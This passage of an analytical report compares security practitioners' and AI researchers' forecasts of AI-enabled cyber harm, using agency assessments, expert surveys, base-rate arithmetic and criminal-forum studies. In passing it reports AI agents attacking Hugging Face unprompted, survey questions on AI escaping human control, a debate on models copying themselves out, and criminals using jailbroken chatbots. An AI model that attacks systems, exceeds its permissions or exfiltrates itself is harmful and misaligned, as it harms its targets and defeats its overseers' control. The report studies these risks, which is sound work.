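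The US intelligence community's *Annual Threat Assessment*, which the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress, is at the other extreme. It covers threats from drug cartels to nuclear missiles and has treated AI largely as a contest between states. The 2025 edition judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This is a very confident statement about a rival's aims, but it would be of little use to a hospital estimating its own risk.

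### Different jobs, and the same gaps

Police stress fraud, impersonation and abuse material, while cyber agencies stress the speed and scale of known techniques. Most of that difference comes from their jobs. The NCSC's 2025 assessment covers break-ins to computer systems and explicitly excludes wider threats such as influence operations. A fraudster who persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings hasn't broken into a computer system, so the case belongs to the police. Where their work overlaps, the agencies describe similar threats. In 2024 the NCSC mainly expected AI to improve social engineering, and a year later Europol described criminals using it for that purpose. Both see AI mainly as a way to make familiar crimes cheaper, faster and more convincing.

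The agencies usually predict whether threats will rise or fall, but not by how much. In 2025 the NCSC was at least 95% sure that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. A researcher who expects a tenfold rise and a practitioner who expects a 5% rise could both cite that forecast in support.

The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments barely cover rare catastrophes and give no probability for mass casualties, a long national blackout or anything like the botnet Amodei later described. They use the NCSC's lowest term, "remote chance", only once, for the prospect of everyone having AI defences by 2027. The missing probabilities don't imply that the NCSC thought catastrophes had a near-zero chance, because its analysts were asking how attackers would use AI over two years, not how bad the worst case could be.

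The attackers in these assessments are also people: spies, criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists. Even the fully automated attack that the NCSC considered unlikely would be started deliberately by a person. Europol went further in the EU-SOCTA and raised the possibility that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI, but it didn't estimate how likely this was or when it might happen.

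In 2026 the agencies talked about shorter timescales, and the NCSC named the states it was worried about. The headline judgements in its annual review still concern people who use AI as a tool, although the review covers July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any person ordering it. The NCSC's judgement that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals doesn't apply to that case, because the hostile actors were the AI agents.

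## What surveys of practitioners, AI researchers and forecasters show

Surveys can show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is and how much they disagree, because each respondent gives a number. Agencies publish almost no probabilities for catastrophes and never show readers how far individual analysts disagreed. The most useful surveys cover US national security professionals, AI experts alongside superforecasters, and specialists in AI risk.

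### 111 national security professionals

The best evidence from the security side comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people answered its questionnaire of more than 70 questions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results in September in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

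The respondents' median best guess for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive was 2032, and about 80% expected it by 2035. IST defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median forecast for AI far beyond human level was 2038, although 20 respondents thought it would never arrive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that these dates are close to professional forecasters' estimates, so this group doesn't fit the stereotype of practitioners who consider only the kinds of cases they have already handled.

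The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so there was almost no agreement. IST's summary web page, *AI and the Future of National Security*, says "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which presents the median as the share of respondents who expected this. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 33% or more, and 87% gave at least 10%.

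Respondents were much less worried about mass deaths. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. 40% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, and 26% put it at 10% or more. Many of them must therefore think that people could lose control of AI without millions dying. In written comments, several described how this could happen through a gradual loss of oversight, in which organisations forget what they have handed over to AI and staff lose the skills to take it back. Like the agencies, though, this group worries most about human attackers. When IST asked for the top three AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI.

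The 111 respondents are not typical security practitioners. IST recruited them through professional networks and referrals, sending 350 invitations and offering $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work. Of those who answered, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. Asked about their expertise, 55% listed technology or technology policy, 16% cybersecurity and 16% intelligence. Only about six people, or 6% of those with government experience, had served in the FBI. Most respondents are closer to the national security officials who read threat assessments than to the responders and detectives who work on cases.

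Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute's support for the project may have added to this bias, because sceptics who recognised the name might well have ignored the invitation. The institute hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

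Some of the numbers need care for other reasons. IST asked for the dates by which respondents thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order and two more gave them exactly backwards. Together they make up about one respondent in six, which suggests that many experienced officials rarely work with probabilities in this form. The headline finding that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable comes from the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, about half the sample. The survey also closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, so the answers don't reflect the event that started much of the autumn's argument.

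### AI experts, superforecasters and the public

The nearest equivalent for AI researchers is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members have answered regular rounds of forecasting questions since June 2025. Late that year it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) come from the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

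Panellists estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Panellists most often expected it to result from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

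Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities than specialists to extreme outcomes, as they did in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Here they gave a slightly higher probability, probably because the threshold is so low. A train crash or a failure in a hospital's systems could kill 50 people. Forecasters who start from past frequencies know that accidents of that size are common, so the hard part is judging whether AI will cause one.

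The answers were very different when the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a slow-progress scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050. In a rapid-progress scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median was 5%. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed so many people, which is close to the practitioners' argument that defenders respond.

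LEAP's organisers also tested whether forecasts differ by profession, although not between security practitioners and AI researchers specifically. After the first three rounds, in 2025, they compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The organisers concluded that the professions broadly expect the same future.

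Individual experts differ widely in their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from the uncertainty each person expressed. When asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the top quarter of experts said at least 50% and the bottom quarter said 10% or less. An organiser who picked one economist and one computer scientist could easily find them far apart, but would be wrong to attribute the gap to their professions.

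LEAP has no group of security practitioners, so this result is limited evidence about their views. LEAP's policy specialists come mostly from think tanks. The 408 comparisons also covered AI's progress and spread rather than the harm it might do, and people who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about whether criminals will succeed with it. With around 70 to 120 people in each group, a moderate difference could go undetected.

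### Two AI panels that disagree

Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their own estimates. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. About 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies.

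The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and participants rated only those on which they claimed expertise. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over five years. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest average probability of catastrophe, at 21.5%. This category covers mass harm from AI's ability to deceive, hack, design weapons or spread itself, whether or not a person directs it. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked just behind.

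| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 111 US national security professionals | AI experts, superforecasters, US public | 272 AI risk specialists in 37 countries |
| When | April–July 2026 | May–June 2026 | September–November 2025 |
| Harm in question | More than 10 million deaths | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm |
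| Deadline | 2050 | 2050 | Late 2030 |
| Answer | 40% of respondents gave at least 5% | Medians of 62%, 70% and 35% | Mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |

No two columns of the table ask the same question, but two of them are close enough for a rough check. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 if it comes at all:

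0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155

That is about a 15% chance by 2031. The figure is approximate, because multiplying two medians does not give exactly what the median expert would say about 2031. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 17.5%.

LEAP's figure of 15% is below the Delphi panel's 21.5%, though it ought to be well above it. The two panels used the same money threshold, but LEAP's death threshold was 50 people and the Delphi panel's was a million. So apart from intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, everything that counts as a catastrophe for the Delphi panel also counts for LEAP. LEAP's experts were also estimating harm from every kind of AI-driven event, while the 21.5% is for one risk out of 24. The real gap must be wider than the two figures show, since part of LEAP's 15% is for events that kill, for example, 60 or 200 people.

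Some of the gap arises because Saeri and colleagues report means and LEAP's organisers report medians. A few very worried people raise a mean much more than a median. If five experts answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, their median is 10% and their mean is about 21%.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates for catastrophe. Someone with no strong view who splits 100 points evenly among five boxes puts 20 in the box for catastrophe, nearly the panel's average. A tendency to put a few points in every box would also help to explain why all 24 risks got at least 5% for catastrophe even when participants assumed sensible precautions.

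The surveys also differ in whom they asked. Saeri and colleagues say that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. They also describe their participants as specialists without a forecasting record. LEAP chose its experts for their standing in computer science, economics, industry or policy, and many of them don't work on risk.

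The difference in timing probably doesn't explain the gap. The Delphi panel finished about six months before LEAP's ninth round, and AI became much better at hacking in between, which should have made the LEAP panel more worried.

If a practitioner panel estimated 15% and a researcher panel 21%, that gap alone would not show that the professions disagree. Two panels of AI experts differ by as much, and the higher estimate came from the question that should have produced the lower one. Before concluding that the professions disagree, a survey organiser would have to rule out differences in recruitment, thresholds, answer format and averaging.

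The teams behind the surveys are also connected. Two of the four IST authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, co-authored the Delphi study, and many of that study's co-authors were also participants in it. The results may still be right, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if unconnected teams had run the surveys.

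### Where the answers agree

The surveys differ least on cyberattacks. IST asked extra cybersecurity questions of anyone who felt qualified, and 42 people answered. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, although only about 18 people in the whole sample listed that as an area of expertise. Of the 42, 57% expected AI to tilt the balance towards attackers in the near term, but 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders. Just over half (52%) called AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws a critical risk, and 35% said the same of AI-assisted social engineering.

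Most of these respondents accepted the first link of the threat chain, capability. About 92% said that current AI agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% that agents could match human experts on specific cyber tasks. In their written answers, they tended to see the danger in old weaknesses that organisations had never fixed. One wrote, "I don't think AI systems will break security", but expected AI to be very efficient at exploiting the gaps most organisations already have. Richard Horne of the NCSC makes much the same argument.

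Academic researchers had reached a similar view a year earlier. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed published experiments and reports of real attacks for each stage of an intrusion. They argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could eventually reverse this. At the time, most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research settings, while AI-assisted phishing, deepfakes and other attacks on people were already widespread. The attacks of summer 2026 have since made the finding about software out of date.

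LEAP's experts were also fairly restrained in forecasting losses from cyber-enabled crime, the question closest to police work. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. For 2031, the median expert forecast $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach roughly $85 billion by 2031. Even in the rapid scenario, then, the median expert expected less than the recent trend would produce, and gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. These forecasts offer little support for a police officer's assumption that AI researchers exaggerate.

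### What practitioners said in public

The best-known practitioner views of 2026 came from the reaction to Amodei's botnet warning in September, not from a survey. Several prominent security people objected on the record, and Johnson collected some of their responses. Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne said the summer's AI break-ins deserved to be taken seriously, but complained that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, said that "we should not accept harmful AI behavior as inevitable or unmanageable". He listed measures companies could take, such as monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting anomalies, and accepted that these would mean giving up some capability and speed.

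Ciaran Martin said that Amodei's scenario was "not a credible warning". He asked how the agents would exploit so many machines, how the botnet would survive on the internet and how it would escape law enforcement. All three questions are about the last step in the chain, whether an attack succeeds and does damage. Martin also objected to company chiefs who describe rogue AI as inevitable but release little information to support their warnings.

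Hardly any of this can be turned into a probability. Matt Tait did give one when he said there was "a zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves out and run elsewhere. His argument that they need a supercomputer is strong for the models of 2026. But no later evidence can raise a probability of zero, and his claim doesn't cover smaller models that need less computing power. A panel organiser should ask someone like Tait for a date and a probability above zero, however small.

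Press coverage doesn't show how common these views are, because journalists look for people with something sharp to say. The 42 people who answered IST's cyber questions gave more mixed answers. None were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said it depended entirely on how the system was built and deployed, which is roughly Hartman's position.

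Security firms and AI companies jointly signed August's "limited window" letter, which was about defending ordinary networks against attack. Only AI company employees signed the July letter warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This fits the survey evidence, in which the two groups agree about the near-term cyber threat and disagree about what happens after that. Signatures are weak evidence of belief, though, because signatories did not have to give a probability, and firms that sell AI or security have commercial reasons to be seen taking the threat seriously.

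### Comparisons that nobody has made

None of these surveys asked separate groups of security practitioners and AI researchers the same question, with the same threshold and deadline. IST and LEAP happened to come close. Both were collecting answers during the same three weeks of 2026, and people from the Forecasting Research Institute worked on both. But IST used a threshold of 10 million deaths, while LEAP used thresholds of 50 deaths and a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, so their answers can't be compared directly.

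The published results also don't separate practitioners by type. IST surveyed intelligence, cybersecurity, defence and diplomatic staff but reports their answers together, except in the optional sections on particular subjects, so readers can't tell whether threat analysts are more worried than diplomats. Police and practitioners outside the United States are almost absent. Some vendor surveys reach far more front-line staff. One in February 2026 covered more than 1,500 security leaders, but a result such as 96% agreeing that AI makes defenders faster can't be compared with a forecast.

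No survey asked the two groups about each link of a threat chain separately. LEAP comes closest, because its slow and rapid scenarios fix the level of AI capability before asking about harm, but its harm estimates combine the number of attempts with the chance of success. IST's cyber questions cover what AI can do and whether it favours attackers or defenders, but not how often attackers will try. So when a practitioner and a researcher give different totals, these surveys can't show which link they disagree about.

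All three sets of answers predate OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, which the two groups interpret differently. Without answers from both groups before and after July 2026, we cannot tell whether the attack brought their views closer together or further apart.

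## Testing whether base rates explain the disagreement

One possible cause of the disagreement is that practitioners trust the record of past attacks, while researchers think AI has made that record out of date. The practitioner's argument goes like this:

1. Attacks of this kind have been rare or minor.
2. The conditions that kept them rare still hold.
3. So attacks of this kind will stay rare.

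Researchers can accept that such attacks have been rare and still reject the conclusion. They usually reply that the attacks were rare because few people had the skill to carry them out, and that AI is now giving that skill to many more.

### Evidence that attacks have been rare

To show that attacks have been rare, a practitioner needs a fairly complete count of past attacks above a fixed size. For power grids, the known cases are few and small. Attackers cut power to about 250,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015 and struck again in 2016, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. UC Santa Cruz (2024) describes the blackouts caused by Industroyer, malware used against Ukraine's grid, as local and hours long. *UK Power Plant Outage Puts Cyber Governance in Focus* (Millares, 2026) reports that a cyberattack in July stopped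 a small British generator for four days, with no risk to the wider system. Johansmeyer (2025), who studies the costs of cyberattacks, writes that the damage is often reversible and that blackouts have not led to significant civil unrest.

In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) quotes a senior US energy official who thinks the threat is escalating, but notes that the US has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

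### Evidence about whether the conditions persist

A record of few attacks can't by itself show that attacks will stay rare. A practitioner also has to say what kept them rare (lack of skill, lack of motive or good defences) and show that it hasn't changed. Self-spreading computer worms are a good test because they became rare and then briefly came back.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. Thirteen appeared before 2005, and fairly unskilled individuals probably wrote many of those. Microsoft then began to filter email and made security updates much easier to install, which raised the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%. Unskilled attackers largely dropped out. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency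 had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya.

This history supports the researcher's view more than the practitioner's. Attacks became rare when defences improved, and returned when someone made the missing skill available to others. AI could spread such skills on a larger scale. Halstead and Righetti describe a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. Its successor in the test, Mythos, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

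Attackers have also held back for reasons other than a lack of skill. The criminals behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a significant attack because it had drawn too much attention. States worry about retaliation and about worms spreading to their allies. AI does little to change these concerns, although it could give the same capabilities to people with less to lose. Software patches reached a record rate in 2026 without a matching rise in attacks, which also suggests that attackers need more than the ability to find flaws.

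People who have read the same history disagree about motives. Halstead and Righetti estimated a 4% chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would release a data-damaging worm within a year if it could. The median estimate was 60% among the four cybersecurity experts they surveyed and 90% among 13 superforecasters. Four experts are too few to represent a profession, but these security experts found the record less reassuring than the researchers did.

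### Which past attacks to count

Three reports that GovAI, a nonprofit research centre on AI governance, published in 2026 cover harms with very different records.

| Feared harm | What has happened so far | What AI would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| More of today's cybercrime and online fraud | About $500 billion in damage a year | A 20% increase, for another $100 billion a year |
| A data-damaging worm that costs over $1 billion | Two since 2009, or about 13% a year | Exploits that only the best hackers can now write |
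| A cyberattack on the US grid that costs $100 billion | Nothing close | The capacity to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets |

The practitioner's argument doesn't apply to ordinary cybercrime, which is common and does a lot of damage. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the worldwide cost at roughly $200 billion for individuals, $200 billion for businesses and $100 billion for extra spending on defence. At that scale, AI could cause as much damage as the worst blackout in the table by making criminals only slightly more productive. The damage would come from more fraud and more break-ins rather than a single dramatic event, so a detective who says that AI will bring more of the same could be describing a very large harm.

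There are almost no past grid cyberattacks to count. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that a $100 billion attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded grid cyberattack. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the 250,000 Ukrainians were without power for six hours, they lost 1.5 million person-hours. A week for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 11,000 times as much.

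Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove. The main limit is the organisational capacity to attack so many sites at once, and the states that may already have that capacity have strong reasons not to use it outside a war. This supports the practitioner, at least for now. A researcher might cite the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that AI could supply coordination too, but those agents attacked one company's computers, not equipment at hundreds of power stations. Van der Merwe thinks $10 billion attacks would be much easier, and that AI companies would do better to set their safety thresholds around those.

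With worms, the choice of period matters most. There were 13 major worms from 1999 to 2004, about two a year, and four from 2005 to 2023, one every five years, which is a tenth of the earlier rate. If we count only worms that damaged data, there were two in each period, and the earlier rate is about three times the later one. A practitioner who believes that modern defences will hold should use the later period, while a researcher who thinks AI will give amateurs back the power they had in 2001 should use the earlier one. Each choice assumes an answer to whether conditions have changed, so neither side can use its own base rate to prove the other wrong.

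The cost of past attacks also depended partly on luck. Seven hours into the WannaCry attack, a security researcher stopped most of the damage by registering a web address that acted as a "kill switch". Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, but that worst-case versions could have cost on the order of $100 billion.

An organiser also has to decide whether to include military operations in the reference class. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) covers a US operation on 3 January 2026. That operation belongs in the reference class for a question about any cyberattack on a grid, but not for one about criminals who use AI.

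### From a quiet decade to a probability

Suppose that a certain kind of attack hasn't happened in the past 10 years. Dividing zero events by 10 years gives a rate of zero, which can't be right, since plenty of things happen for the first time. A common solution is the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for when little is known about a rate. For counts of events, it works as if half an event had already happened:

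expected rate = (0 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.05 a year

That is one attack every 20 years. If we knew this rate for certain, the chance of at least one attack in the next three years would be 1 − e^(−0.05 × 3), or about 14%. But the true rate could be higher or lower, and averaging over all the rates that fit a quiet decade gives a slightly lower answer:

P(at least one attack in 3 years) = 1 − √(10 / (10 + 3)) ≈ 12%

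If AI multiplies the rate by *m*, three years at the new rate are equivalent to 3*m* years at the old one, so the formula becomes 1 − √(10 / (10 + 3*m*)).

| AI multiplies the rate by | Chance of at least one attack in 3 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (AI helps defenders more) | 7% |
| 1 (no change) | 12% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 50% |

A practitioner who says 12% and a researcher who says 50% may agree about everything that has happened so far but disagree about the multiplier to apply to the base rate. An organiser should ask both for their multipliers directly.

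Someone who is unsure of the multiplier should average the resulting probabilities, not the multipliers. If there is a 30% chance that AI multiplies the rate by 10 and a 70% chance that it changes nothing, the overall probability is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 24%. Putting the average multiplier of 3.7 into the formula gives 31%, which is too high.

The 12% is itself uncertain. A different standard prior, which adds a whole event instead of half, gives 23%, so the choice of prior matters about as much as whether AI doubles the rate. Counting 20 years without an event instead of 10 gives 7%. The formula also ignores how extreme the event is, giving the same 12% for a $10 billion attack on the grid and a $100 billion one, because neither has happened. For the most extreme cases, it is better to estimate how often smaller attacks occur and what share of them could grow that large.

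### Estimating the multiplier

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a way to do this in stages. Like Murray and colleagues, the modellers start from the risk without AI, which they estimate from threat intelligence, case studies and expert review. They then choose measurable indicators of AI's ability, such as scores on hacking benchmarks, and use a Delphi study to help estimate how much to raise each part of the risk for a given score. The method can therefore draw on both practitioners, who know most about the baseline, and researchers, who know most about the indicators.

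The multiplier depends on the number of attacks as well as their quality. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this formula:

extra harm from AI = *q* × N₀ × P × H

N₀ is the number of attacks without AI, *q* is the ratio of extra AI-enabled attacks to N₀, P is the success rate of those extra attacks, and H is the harm each successful one does. If the extra attacks succeed as often as ordinary ones, the multiplier is 1 + *q*. A multiplier of 10 would require nine extra attacks for every ordinary one.

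A practitioner may find that absurd, because there aren't nine new criminals waiting to start for each existing one. The researchers answer that the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes attackers who have technical skill but are short of human labour. Once agents do the work, an attack that seldom succeeds can still be profitable. Even if AI-run attacks succeeded only a tenth as often as ordinary ones, 90 extra attempts for each existing one would produce the same tenfold rise. Rob T. Lee's objection to Amodei's botnet applies here too, since someone has to pay for those attempts.

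Halstead and Righetti asked survey participants to imagine that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write top-level exploits within three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. The median cybersecurity expert then gave a 41% chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, 3.5 times the estimate without that capability. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the estimate without it. These figures imply rough baselines of 12% and 5%, so the two groups differed more about the baseline than about how much AI would multiply the risk.

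Only eight experts took part in that round, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The security experts again gave the higher numbers, the opposite of what we'd expect if experience of past cases made people complacent. But these experts were specialists in AI and cybersecurity, not a cross-section of incident responders.

Researchers' forecasts imply a smaller effect for ordinary cybercrime. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected US losses in 2031 to be about 1.5 times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. So a single multiplier for all AI threats makes little sense. A plausible multiplier is perhaps 1.5 for fraud and 3 or more for worms, and nobody has a good estimate for the grid.

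### Poor data on past attacks

All these calculations assume that we know how many attacks have happened, but for smaller attacks we often don't. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) covers the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. It also revealed a second event, also from December 2025, that nobody had disclosed publicly.

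If a decade that seemed quiet actually contained one attack, the three-year chance rises from 12% to 33%, the same increase a fourfold multiplier would produce. If we would notice only half of such attacks, ten quiet years give only as much evidence as five, and the chance is 21%. We don't need to worry about missing enormous attacks, since nobody would miss a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people.

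Underreporting is worse for everyday crime. Estimates of the share of victims who report range from about 10% to 18%. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate how underreporting affects estimates of total losses, starting from the $16.6 billion that people reported to the FBI in 2024. If that is a tenth of American losses, and losses elsewhere are proportional to GDP, the world total is about $630 billion. If victims report 90% of losses, it is about $70 billion. They estimate the total at $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI could add $100 billion a year and the statistics would not clearly show it. The totals are therefore weak evidence for practitioners who see no AI effect in them and for researchers who credit a rise to AI.

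There is also no agreed definition of AI involvement. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts any use of AI by an attacker, and it found no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Under this broad definition, the base rate is already high. One anonymous expert in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues thought attacks involving AI had already passed the study's threshold for catastrophe, which the expert put at $20 billion a year. Under a narrow definition, such as attacks that AI runs with little human help, the record begins in about 2025 and is too short to give a useful rate.

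An older forecasting tournament had the same lack of data. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023) put 43 cybersecurity questions to the public on the forecasting site Metaculus and reported the results in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament*. Six questions had no clear answer, some because companies had stopped publishing the annual figures they depended on, such as the average price of a ransomware kit in Microsoft's reports. They concluded that policy makers need data that doesn't depend on what private firms choose to publish.

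The results favoured base rates. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions, 30 resolved to "no", including some about events that had already happened once. This supports practitioners less than it seems to, because most questions covered about a year, before AI agents could hack, and many asked about dramatic events. On the few questions that asked for a number or a date, the forecasters did worse than Metaculus users normally do. Brooks and colleagues had expected experienced practitioners to judge rare events better than the public, but they had no separate group of practitioners to compare. They recommended recruiting one next time and asking fewer questions about rare shocks.

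### Claims that can't be proved wrong

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2016) pointed out that a claim that something will happen can't be proved wrong unless it comes with a time limit. Better data would not solve this problem. If someone warns that hackers will guess a six-letter password, years without a break-in don't disprove the warning, because hackers could still guess it later. Herley had used such a password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident.

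Nobody can therefore show by observation that a defence is unnecessary, because we can only see that a system without it hasn't failed so far, not that it is secure. The list of defences keeps growing, since new attacks can always justify adding one and no experience can justify dropping one. Herley was writing about ordinary security advice, so practitioners make unfalsifiable claims too. They may recognise the pattern quickly in warnings about AI because they know it from their own work.

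The claim that "AI could take over the internet" is hard to refute. "Attacks will stay rare" is easier, because a run of large attacks would refute it, but practitioners can still defend it by deciding afterwards that an attack was of a different kind. To be tested fairly, both claims need a date, a threshold and a named judge.

Even then, a few years without an attack would not settle the dispute. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI has left the rate unchanged and that AI has multiplied it by 10. After three years without an attack, the probability they give to the tenfold increase should fall only from 50% to 36%. If an attack did happen, it should rise to 80%. A panel that needs an answer sooner has to use data that accumulate faster, such as failed attempts, small intrusions and the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use.

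## Testing whether operational knowledge explains the disagreement

Practitioners' operational knowledge is a second possible cause of the disagreement. Besides knowing how often attacks have happened, practitioners have seen what attackers want, what they can afford and where their plans go wrong. A researcher who sees a model get much better at hacking may expect much more harm. A practitioner may expect little change, having rarely met an attacker whose main problem was a lack of technical ability. If the practitioner is right, better AI should so far have made little difference to crimes that depend mainly on something other than technical ability.

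### What criminals find difficult

Some of the best public evidence comes from criminals talking to one another. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, 2026) used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 threads that contained AI-related words and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two coders read 3,203 of these threads closely, and one of them then read more than 20,000 other discussions.

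Beginners got little out of AI because they couldn't tell which part of an AI-written program had broken, and the forums already offered ready-made scripts, some of them free. People who could already program saved time on routine jobs such as looking up error messages. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with AI built into it. Forum members had been excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions, but the apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better.

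Many forum members want only a few hundred dollars a week from spam websites, fake social media accounts or romance scams. They also have good reason to stick with old methods, because they have no investors to cover the loss if they spend months on a new one and it fails. The harder part of the business is often the dull work of administration, dealing with customers and "cashing out" (turning stolen money or goods into funds they can safely spend). Police and payment companies try to make cashing out difficult, and a better hacking model doesn't change that.

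Suppose a fraud gang spends 10% of its working hours on programming, 60% on writing to victims and 30% on moving money and replacing blocked accounts. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the same work takes 91% of the original time, so the gang can run about 10% more frauds. If AI also makes the writing three times faster, the work takes 51% of the original time, and the gang can run nearly twice as many frauds as it did without AI. Moving money and replacing accounts would then take up most of its time, so further gains in writing or programming would help much less.

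Hughes and colleagues found criminals using AI roughly where this example would suggest. They had adopted it for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where they send huge numbers of messages for a small return on each. Even there the gains were limited. Romance scammers complained that victims had become warier and that some now preferred to talk to a chatbot.

The study then examined threads up to 10 July 2026. From January, large numbers of forum members had started using Claude for programming, much as ordinary programmers had. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Those who used AI agents mostly gave them dull administrative jobs. This use of agents gives some support to researchers who expect more harm, because administration was one of the things that had kept criminal businesses small.

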